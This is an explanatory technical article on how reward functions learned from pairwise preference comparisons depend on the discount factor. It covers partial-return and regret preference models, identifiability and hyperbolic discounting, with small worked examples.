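# How reward functions learned from pairwise preferences depend on the discount factor

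## What are learned rewards, pairwise preferences and discount factors?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings a high total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. In chess the rule is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. It is harder to write for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). An engineer can write a rule that roughly captures such a task in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but training on it will often produce unwanted behaviour that still scores well.

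People can usually recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write a rule for it. Researchers therefore show a person, the rater, two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and fit a reward function to the answers. The agent then trains on this learned reward function as if it had come with the task.

The best behaviour depends on both the reward function and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied once for every step of delay. Raters who compare two clips never state a discount factor, but whoever trains the agent has to pick one. Whether this choice changes the agent's behaviour depends on what the raters had in mind when they compared the clips and on how well the learned reward function matches it.

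### Returns, policies and values

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of start states, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For tasks that end, such as games, it is convenient to treat the end as an extra state, called the absorbing state, in which the agent stays forever and receives 0 reward.

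If the agent receives the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is the discounted total:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. In between, a reward's weight shrinks geometrically with delay. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Discounting also keeps totals finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, whereas at γ = 1 the sum grows without limit.

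A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks below a guaranteed safe trip and above staying parked.

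A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Three functions describe optimal behaviour. The optimal state value, V*(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and acts optimally. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that first takes action a, whether or not that is wise, and acts optimally from then on. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), is the difference between them. In formulas, where E stands for the average over possible next states:

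Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. Its size is the expected return the agent gives up by taking the action. All three functions contain γ, directly or through V*, so they generally change when γ changes.

### A task with two possible answers

A very small deterministic task is enough to show the effect. In the start state, the agent chooses between two actions. "Short" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. "Long" gives a reward of 0 and leads to a middle state, where the only action, "finish", gives a reward of 2 and ends the task.

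"Short" has a return of 1 at any discount factor. "Long" has a return of 0 + γ × 2 = 2γ, because the reward of 2 arrives one step later. "Long" is better when γ is above 0.5, "short" is better when γ is below 0.5, and the two tie at 0.5.

| γ | Q* of "short" | Q* of "long" | V* of the start state | A* of "short" | A* of "long" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | short |
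| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | long |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | long |

The rewards are the same in every row. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues say that a reward function and a discount factor rank behaviours as a pair. The ranking often depends on the discount factor in larger tasks too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) remark in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that sequential tasks would otherwise be much easier to solve, because one could set γ to 0 and pick the action with the highest immediate reward.

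### How a reward function is fitted to comparisons

A rater sees stretches of behaviour called segments. Each segment is a sequence of states and actions without rewards, and a segment of length n contains n actions and n + 1 states. The rater labels each pair of segments, and researchers store the label as two numbers, μ₁ and μ₂. These are 1 and 0 if the rater prefers the first segment, 0 and 1 if the rater prefers the second, and 0.5 each for a tie.

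To get from labels to rewards one needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to the other. Nearly all work in the field starts by giving each segment a score. The usual score is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment, with or without discounting:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The probability of a choice then follows from the difference between the two scores:

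P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between the scores grows. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, and economists call it a binary logit model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

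In the small task, let the first segment be "long" followed by "finish", and the second "short" followed by one idle step in the absorbing state, so that both have length 2. Without discounting, their scores are 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 0 = 1. The difference is 1, so under the model the probability that a rater prefers the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Fitting runs this calculation backwards. The learner starts with some guess at the reward function, computes the probability that the guess gives to each label, and adjusts the guess to make the actual labels more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

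loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred) ]

In the worked case, each choice of "long" adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss, and each choice of "short" adds about 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 choose "long", the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(73/27), or about 1. Many ways of dividing reward among the steps produce that difference, and comparisons between other segments rule some of them out.

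The size of the learned rewards reflects how consistently people choose. If every reward in the small task were ten times larger, the gap would be 10 and the model would predict that practically every rater picks "long". Some versions add a separate "temperature" parameter for this consistency, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly leave it out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) because rescaling the rewards has the same effect. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. This lowers the probability in the worked case from 0.73 to 0.71.

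This procedure makes two simplifications. First, it treats all the answers as if they came from a single rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score also reflects how the comparisons were sampled and modelled. Second, it uses the partial return, which leaves out everything that happens after the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were, which has quite different consequences for the discount factor.

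### The 2017 experiments

Around 2012, before the method took its present form, Akrour and co-workers learned from preferences between whole trajectories, and Wilson and co-workers used shorter trajectories with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, later brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent both the policy and the reward function. Their raters compared clips of one to two seconds from simulated robots and Atari games. The instructions told raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. As the answers came in, the researchers refitted the reward function and the agent kept training against the latest version.

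With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks, but results on the Atari games were more mixed. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this method as the standard framework, with the same logistic formula and loss.

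### Three discount factors

A discount factor enters this procedure at three points, and nothing forces the three values to agree.

The rater's discount factor is the one implicit in a person's judgments. It is near 1 for a rater who cares little about when things happen in a clip, and lower for an impatient rater. Nobody can observe it directly, and it may not exist as a single number. Knox and colleagues point out that psychologists and economists have firmly established that people do not typically discount by a constant factor per step. A popular alternative is hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gently afterwards.

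The difference appears when both options are delayed equally. Suppose a rater discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + 2d). Offered the small task now, this rater values "short" at 1 and "long" at 2/3, and prefers "short". If the whole task starts five steps later, the values are 1/11 and 2/13, and the rater prefers "long". A constant γ cannot produce this reversal, because five extra steps multiply both values by the same γ⁵. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that discounting by a constant factor is the only form that keeps preferences consistent over time. Experiments have found reversals of the hyperbolic kind in people, so "the rater's discount factor" is a useful idealisation.

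The learning discount factor is the γ used to score segments when fitting the reward function. Christiano and colleagues did not discount rewards, which is equivalent to γ = 1, and noted that this assumes the rater is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. They said it would also be reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the rater's own discounting. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) scores segments by discounted reward instead.

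The planning discount factor is the γ in the return that the agent maximises once it has a learned reward function. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the Atari games, but did not discount when learning the reward. The difference is modest within a 25-step Atari clip, where the last step has 79% of the first step's weight in planning and 100% in learning. But the agent plans far beyond the length of a clip. At 15 steps per second, a reward 20 seconds away has only about 5% of the weight of an immediate one in planning.

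Discount factors used for planning are often chosen for reasons unrelated to anyone's patience. Knox and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning algorithms' need for discount factors below the task's true one as a weakness. A low value can also be a deliberate safeguard against errors in an agent's model of its environment, which compound as the agent plans further ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work by Jiang and co-workers in which intermediate discount factors did best, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

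A mismatch can reverse the agent's choice even when the agent plans with the rater's discount factor. Suppose that factor is 0.6 and the rater judges by discounted partial return. "Long" followed by "finish" is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 1 for "short", so the rater leans towards "long" by a gap of 0.2. Suppose also that a reward function is fitted to many such answers with a learning discount factor of 1 and, for simplicity, the rewards of "short" and "long" are held at their true values of 1 and 0. To reproduce the gap of 0.2, the learned reward for "finish" must be 1.2 instead of 2. This reward already includes the rater's discounting, so an agent that plans with γ = 0.6 discounts the delay a second time. It values "long" at 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 and takes "short". With γ = 1, it would have taken "long".

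Knox and colleagues suspect that it is best to use the rater's discount factor for both learning and planning. This works in this example, where learning with a discount factor of 0.6 recovers the reward of 2, and planning with 0.6 then picks "long". However, they call their advice speculative, and it requires knowing the rater's discount factor, which nobody can observe.

For any set of comparisons, we can ask whether the learned reward function changes with the learning discount factor, and whether the best policy for a fixed learned reward function changes with the planning discount factor. In the example, both change. A more awkward case is when the learned reward function is the same under every learning discount factor, but the best policy still depends on the planning discount factor. The comparisons then cannot be used to choose γ, even though that choice determines what the agent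 does.

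## When do comparisons reveal the discount factor?

If raters judge by partial return, comparisons between single steps cannot reveal it. The score of a segment of length n is a sum that runs from r₀ to γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁, and when n = 1 only the first term remains:

score = γ⁰r₀ = r₀

At γ = 0, the factor γ⁰ becomes 0⁰. Knox and colleagues follow the usual convention and set it to 1, so even an agent that ignores future rewards counts its immediate reward in full. A one-step segment therefore has the same score at every discount factor. The choice probabilities depend only on the scores, and the loss depends only on these probabilities and the labels, so neither depends on γ when every segment is one step long.

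The small task has three steps worth comparing, with rewards of 1 for "short", 0 for "long" and 2 for "finish":

| Comparison | Difference in score | Share of raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| "short" against "long" | 1 − 0 = 1 | 73% |
| "finish" against "short" | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% |
| "finish" against "long" | 2 − 0 = 2 | 88% |

A patient rater with γ = 0.9 and an impatient one with γ = 0.3 give these answers in the same proportions. A learner recovers the same differences between rewards whatever γ it assumes. It can recover only the differences, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged. But the patient rater wants the agent to take "long", and the impatient one wants it to take "short".

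In the first row of the table, 73% prefer "short" only because its reward comes immediately. Raters who would take "long" if they were playing the task themselves would produce the same 73%, so the row doesn't show what the agent should do in the start state.

More answers do not help identify γ, because every new label comes from the same three percentages. Letting the learner adjust γ along with the rewards does not help either. The loss does not contain γ, so its gradient with respect to γ is 0, and gradient descent leaves γ at its starting value.

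Knox and colleagues turn this observation into a formal result about identifiability. They imagine a dataset in which every pair of segments of length n appears infinitely often, with labels generated by a preference model from a true reward function and a true discount factor. The learner is given the task's states, actions and transition probabilities, but not the reward function or γ, and it chooses a combination of the two that minimises the loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for any task and any segment length, every combination that minimises the loss has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor.

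The partial-return model fails this test at n = 1. In the small task, the true rewards combined with γ = 0.3 perfectly fit the answers of a rater with γ = 0.9. The definition requires a model to pass at every length, so this one failure doesn't settle whether longer segments can reveal the discount factor. It still matters in practice because chatbot training, the best-known use of comparisons, relies on one-step segments.

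### Two-step segments

With two steps, the discount factor enters the score. Take again the pair of "long" followed by "finish" and "short" followed by an idle step. It is convenient to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. Under the logistic model the log-odds are simply the difference in score:

log-odds of choosing "long" = (0 + 2γ) − (1 + 0) = 2γ − 1

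Patient and impatient raters now give different answers. At γ = 0.9, the log-odds of choosing "long" are 0.8, so 69% of raters choose it. At γ = 0.25, the log-odds are −0.5, so 38% choose it.

That does not yet mean that a learner can read γ off the answers. Suppose the raters' discount factor is 0.9, so that 69% choose "long". The learner takes the rewards of "short" and "long" as known and looks for the reward x of "finish". If it assumes a learning discount factor γ_L, it has to solve γ_L × x − 1 = 0.8, which gives x = 1.8/γ_L. An agent then plans with this reward and a planning discount factor γ_P. "Short" is worth 1 to the agent in every case, and "long" is worth the following:

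| Learning discount factor | Inferred reward for "finish" | Value of "long" when planning at 0.5 | Value of "long" when planning at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

All three rows reproduce the 69% exactly, so the fit can't be used to choose among them. The raters prefer "long", but an agent that learns with a discount factor of 1 and plans with 0.5 picks "short", because it values "long" at 0.9 and "short" at 1. If it learns with the correct factor and still plans with 0.5, the two actions tie.

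The value of "long" in the table is always 1.8 × γ_P/γ_L, so only the ratio of the two factors matters here, and two wrong factors can cancel out. For example, a learner that assumes 0.5 inflates the reward for "finish" to 3.6, but planning at 0.5 brings the value of "long" back to 1.8. The agent chooses wrongly when the planning factor is less than 1/1.8, or about 56%, of the learning factor.

### The same step at two positions

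The wrong factors survived because "finish" only ever appeared as the second step. Now add a comparison in which it comes first: "finish" followed by an idle step, against "short" followed by an idle step. The log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1, and 73% of raters prefer "finish". The learner has two equations for its two unknowns:

x − 1 = 1

γx − 1 = 0.8

The first gives x = 2, and the second then gives γ = 0.9. In general, a step with reward r adds r to the score when it is the first step of a segment and γᵏr when it comes k steps later. The ratio of the later contribution to the earlier one is γᵏ.

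A learner with γ fixed at 0.5 cannot fit both comparisons exactly. The first requires a reward of 2 for "finish" and the second requires 3.6, but a reward function gives the step only one number. If both comparisons are equally common, the best compromise is about 2.4. With this reward, the learner predicts that 80% of raters prefer "finish" in the first comparison and 55% prefer "long" in the second, but the actual shares are 73% and 69%. The loss is higher than at γ = 0.9, so a learner that can adjust γ will move towards the true value.

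The difference can be hard to detect, however. A learner that assumes γ = 1 predicts the same share, 71%, for both comparisons. The real shares are 73% and 69%, and researchers would need roughly 1,900 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. The total, about 3,800 answers, is more than five times the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used to train each of their simulated robots. Longer segments make the difference easier to detect, because γᵏ falls further below 1 as k grows.

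The argument so far assumes that the learner knows the reward for "long". If it must also estimate that reward, r, the second equation becomes r + 2γ = 1.8, which has a solution for every γ. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 sets r to 0.8, and one that assumes γ = 1 sets it to −0.2. In two-step segments, "long" always comes first and "finish" always follows it, so r can offset any error in γ.

A better test delays a whole choice by one step. Suppose an extra step, "enter", leads into the start state. Raters choose between the two routes as before, then choose again with "enter" placed in front of both (idle steps pad the shorter clips). The reward for "enter" appears in both scores and cancels. Every other reward arrives one step later, which multiplies the log-odds by γ. They fall from 0.8 to 0.72, and the share for "long" falls from 69% to 67%. The learner can therefore recover γ as the ratio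 of the log-odds without knowing any reward in advance. The test fails only if raters are indifferent between the two routes, because the log-odds are then 0 in both comparisons.

Whether a dataset reveals γ therefore depends on which clips it pairs. Longer segments make identification possible, but they do not guarantee it.

### When theory takes the discount factor as given

Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that γ is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what unlimited data of various kinds can determine about a reward function, but treats γ as a fixed part of the task, like the transition probabilities. Knox and colleagues point out that this earlier work takes the discount factor as given without discussing it further.

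The method is to group all reward functions that would generate the same data. No amount of that data can distinguish between functions in the same group. This is a problem only if those functions give different results for what the researcher wants to compute, such as the optimal policies.

The most favourable case is a dataset of logistic choices between possible segments of every length. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a dataset determines the reward of every transition that can occur. They attribute this result to the great variety of comparisons, including those between a single step and an empty segment. An empty segment has a score of 0, so the log-odds of such a comparison equal the step's reward and do not depend on γ. Once the rewards are known, γ could be inferred from comparisons involving any two-step segment whose second step has a non-zero reward, so it would not need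 to be assumed known. Real datasets are much less varied and often contain clips of only one length. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on segment length to future work.

The assumption does real work when raters compare only complete trajectories from the start. In that case Skalse and colleagues show that the data leave room for a change called potential shaping. It starts from a function Φ that gives a number to every state (0 for the absorbing state), and changes the rewards as follows:

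new r(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel over a trajectory because each step adds γΦ for the state it reaches, and the next step, after discounting, subtracts the same amount. Only the start state's term remains, and it doesn't affect the comparisons if Φ is the same in every possible start state. Ng and co-workers proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policies, so the ambiguity looks harmless.

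But the formula contains γ, and the cancellation works only if the agent plans with the same γ. In the small task, suppose the raters' discount factor is 0.9, the start state has a potential of 0, and the middle state has a potential of 1, 0 or −1. The reward for "short" stays at 1.

| Φ of the middle state | Reward for "long" | Reward for "finish" | Return of "long" at γ = 0.9 | Return of "long" at γ = 0.5 |
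|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Raters who compare the two complete routes give the same answer under all three reward functions, and an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 takes "long" under all three. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 takes "long" under the first, is indifferent under the second, and takes "short" under the third. The guarantee about optimal policies therefore holds only for the assumed discount factor.

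Skalse and colleagues also stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the raters' errors. In the logistic model, a rater errs more often when two scores are close, so the error rate shows how large the gap is. Raters who never err reveal only which score is higher. In the two-step comparison, they would all choose "long" whether γ was 0.51 or 1, and a learner could conclude only that γ exceeds 0.5. A precise estimate of γ therefore relies on raters' errors, and it can be wrong if the learner makes the wrong assumption about how those errors depend on the gap.

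### Raters without a constant discount factor

People typically don't discount by a constant factor γ, although the calculations so far assume that each rater does. Knox and colleagues cite a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue for this point, and allow an exception for people trained to discount by a constant factor, as in some financial work.

With general discounting, a reward t steps away has weight d(t), with d(0) = 1. Exponential discounting uses d(t) = γᵗ, and hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. One-step comparisons involve only d(0), so they give no information about the shape of the discounting. Two-step comparisons also involve d(1), but this one weight can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. For example, d(1) = 0.9 fits both an exponential rater with γ = 0.9 and a hyperbolic rater with k = 1/9.

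Three-step segments begin to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting, but only slightly, because the weights at a delay of two steps are 0.81 and 0.82 respectively. At a delay of 100 steps, the exponential weight is about 0.00003 and the hyperbolic weight is about 0.08. An agent that uses short clips to plan 100 steps ahead is extrapolating, and the result depends almost entirely on whether it assumes exponential or hyperbolic discounting.

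Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour instead of their comparisons. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives an example in which a person can go home (reward 0) or buy a gym membership (−1). After buying, the person can go home (0) or exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). The person discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t).

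Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home, so the person pays for the membership and never uses it. It is not obvious whether the policy that should count as optimal is the one that looks best at the outset or the one the person would endorse at the gym.

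Skalse and Abate consider three models of how a person who discounts non-exponentially might act. They find that, in general, such a person's behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. This holds for any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, because the information is missing from the data. Evans and co-workers (2015), Chan and co-workers (2019) and Schultheis and co-workers (2022) had earlier built algorithms for hyperbolic discounters, but Skalse and Abate note that none of these papers formally characterises what the algorithms can identify.

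Their theorems are about behaviour and do not carry over directly to comparisons. But suppose a rater in the gym example has the same hyperbolic discounting and compares clips by partial return. Two clips both begin with buying, then one continues with exercise and the other with going home. They score 1 and −1 respectively, so the log-odds in favour of exercise are 2, and the rater chooses it 88% of the time. If the first step is cut from both clips, the scores become −1 and 0, the log-odds become −1, and the rater chooses exercise only 27% of the time.

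This is the delay test from above. A rater with a constant γ could never produce these answers, because the extra step would multiply the log-odds by γ, which cannot change their sign. Comparisons of this kind can therefore show that a rater does not discount exponentially, whatever the rewards are.

Fitting a constant γ despite this warning can give a badly wrong estimate. If the data contain only these two comparisons, in equal numbers, the loss is lowest at γ = 0, which would mean that the rater gives no weight to future rewards. This rater actually gives half weight to a reward one step away and a third to a reward two steps away.

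Knox and colleagues see segment comparisons as a strong candidate application for methods that handle hyperbolic discounting directly. One such method approximates hyperbolic discounting with a mixture of exponential discounters. The average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), the discounting in the gym example, so an agent can estimate values under several constant discount factors at once and average them. Knox and colleagues add that such methods have so far had no clear use beyond helping agents learn better internal representations.

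### What practitioners do

Most practitioners don't try to infer γ. They usually fit the reward function with undiscounted sums and then plan with a discount factor slightly below 1. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) confirm in *SP3O* that most of the literature models preferences with undiscounted sums.

The pattern goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues. Their clips of simulated robots lasted 15 to 60 steps, so at their planning factor of 0.995 the last step of the longest clips had 74% of the first step's weight. Some of their instructions also encouraged raters to ignore timing. When a robot arm had to reach a target, raters had to judge it worse for the arm to be near for a while and far for a while, in either order, than to stay at an intermediate distance throughout.

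A recent example is *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which trains robot arms to open doors and windows and press handles. Its preference model sums rewards over 50-step segments without discounting, and the agent then plans with γ = 0.99. At that rate, the 50th step has 61% of the weight of the first, and a reward 200 steps away has 13%. The better of the paper's two variants nevertheless reached an average success rate of 97% on six simulated tasks.

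That figure is only partly reassuring. In the simulated tasks, a script replaced the human rater and always preferred the segment with the higher benchmark reward, so there was no human impatience to misjudge. Because γ stayed at 0.99 throughout, the success rates also do not show how much the mismatch affected performance. The mismatch should do little damage over short delays, since the ratio between the planning and learning factors is 0.99, far above the 0.56 at which the agent in the small task went wrong. But the ratio compounds with every step of delay, so late rewards can lose much of their weight.

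*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses a preference model with discounting, but it generates the synthetic labels for one of its two sets of robot-arm tasks from undiscounted reward totals over 32-step segments. A learner that applied the model to those labels with γ below 1 would assume a more impatient rater than the one that produced them.

Knox and colleagues tentatively advise using the rater's own discount factor throughout. They also think the evidence on human discounting should make researchers sceptical of fixing a discount factor below 1 for learning. They set it to 1 in most of their own work, and they say the subject still lacks a rigorous treatment.

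The worked examples support part of this advice. In the two-step comparison, using the same factor for learning and planning protected the agent even when that factor was wrong. With one-step segments, using the same factor gives no such protection, because the learning factor doesn't affect the learned rewards, so they can't compensate for a wrong factor in planning. Knox and colleagues say in their later paper that the choice of γ is then arbitrary, and someone has to supply it from outside the comparisons.

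Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, define the goal without choosing a discount factor. They assume that people rank possible futures by expected discounted reward in the limit as γ approaches 1. People then always prefer the future with the higher average reward per step, and differences in accumulated reward decide between futures with equal averages. Because this limit is assumed, there is no γ to infer from the comparisons. In the small task, the assumption always favours "long", which is right for the patient rater but wrong for the impatient one.

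Assmus and colleagues instead use the same γ in the preference model and the agent's objective. Several raters compare each pair of segments, and the method converts the share of votes into a difference in score, which it uses to improve the policy directly, without a reward function. A partial return restarts discounting at the beginning of each segment, so a segment from late in a trajectory would count as much as an early one. To correct for this, the method samples a segment that starts t steps into a trajectory with probability proportional to γᵗ. This approach requires raters to discount at the agent's rate, which is a strong assumption given the evidence on human discounting.

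Their preference model also differs from partial return in how it treats the last step. The rater adds the discounted rewards of all earlier steps to a discounted estimate of the return from the last step onwards, assuming the agent carries on as it does now. For a one-step segment, only this estimate is left. In the small task, if the estimate is accurate, "long" then scores 2γ and "short" scores 1. With γ = 0.9, 69% of raters prefer "long" as a single step, and with γ = 0.3 only 40% do. Under partial return, the share was 27% in both cases. One-step comparisons therefore depend on the discount factor unless raters ignore what happens after the clip ends.

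## What if people judge decisions instead of adding up rewards?

Suppose an agent moves through a grid and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. A rater compares two clips, each two steps long and starting four steps from the goal. The agent heads for the goal in one clip and walks away from it in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly. Knox and colleagues begin their argument against the model with a pair like this, and suspect that most people would choose the agent that heads for the goal.

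Chess has the same problem. Every move before the last has a reward of 0, so any two clips from the middle of a game have the same partial return, even if a player gives away the queen in one of them. The worse clip can also have the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalised within its clip, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

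To score the decisions in a clip, Knox and colleagues use regret, the expected return that the agent gives up by not acting optimally.

### From partial return to regret

In a task without chance, the regret of a single step is the best return available before the step minus what is still available after it:

step regret = V*(s) − [r + γV*(s′)]

The regret of a segment is the discounted sum of these losses. The values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves:

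regret = V*(s₀) − [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ)]

The bracket contains the partial return. Regret also depends on how good the agent's situation was at the start and end of the clip.

In the grid, with γ = 1, V* is minus the number of steps to the goal. The clip that heads for the goal ends two steps away and has a regret of −4 − [−2 − 2] = 0. The other clip ends six steps away and has a regret of −4 − [−2 − 6] = 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them.

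The choice probability again follows the logistic curve, but now less regret is better:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of second − regret of first))

The model predicts that 98% of raters prefer the agent that heads for the goal. With γ = 0.9, the regret of walking away falls to about 2.3 and the predicted share falls to 91%, because the four extra steps come later and are discounted. With γ = 0, the model predicts an even split because every move has the same immediate reward.

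Chance complicates the formula. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 once in a hundred draws, so that buying it is worth −1 on average and not buying it is worth 0. A clip of a winning ticket has a reward of 98 and a regret of 0 − 98 = −98, which beats any clip of sensible behaviour. To remove this effect, Knox and colleagues add a correction for luck to each step:

luck = [r + γV*(s′)] − Q*(s, a)

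Luck is the amount by which the outcome beat the action's average. For the winning ticket it is 98 − (−1) = 99, which brings the regret to 1. For a losing ticket it is −2 − (−1) = −1, which lowers the regret from 2 to 1. Both clips now have the same regret because they show the same decision.

With the correction, the regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The general form, with discounting, is:

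regret = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹A*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

Real raters may not correct for luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers phrase the question. For people who judge outcomes, they suggest the version that doesn't correct for luck.

### One-step clips and the discount factor

If the task is deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the regret and partial return models give the same probabilities. In the small task, for example, both models give log-odds of 2γ − 1 for preferring "long" followed by "finish" over "short" followed by an idle step.

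One-step clips break this agreement, because "long" on its own ends in the middle state with the reward of 2 still to come. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the first step in each comparison:

| Comparison | Partial return, any γ | Regret, γ = 0.3 | Regret, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" against "long" | 73% | 60% | 31% |
| "finish" against "short" | 73% | 50% | 69% |
| "finish" against "long" | 88% | 60% | 50% |

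If raters judge by regret, the majority preference in the first row depends on γ. The clip still lasts one step, but the rater's judgment of "long" now includes what comes afterwards. Q* of "long" is 0 + 2γ, and V* of the start state is the larger of 1 and 2γ.

In the rows with "finish", raters with γ = 0.9 don't prefer it to "long", even though "finish" brings the largest reward in the task. "Finish" is the only action available in the middle state, so taking it can't be a mistake, and its regret is 0 at every discount factor.

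### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable even when the learner does not know γ, given unlimited answers about every pair of segments. The partial-return model is not identifiable under the same conditions.

1. A combination of reward function and discount factor minimises the loss only if it reproduces the raters' choice probability for every pair.
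2. Regret is never negative. If γ is above 0, a segment has a regret of 0 exactly when every action in it is optimal.
3. Raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, so their answers rank all segments. Those with zero regret share the top place.
4. Every optimal action appears in some top segment, because the agent can take it and carry on optimally. No other action appears there at a step that counts. The top segments therefore reveal all the optimal actions in every state.
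5. A policy is optimal if and only if it takes only optimal actions. The learned combination ranks the segments as the raters do, so it has the same top segments and the same optimal policies.

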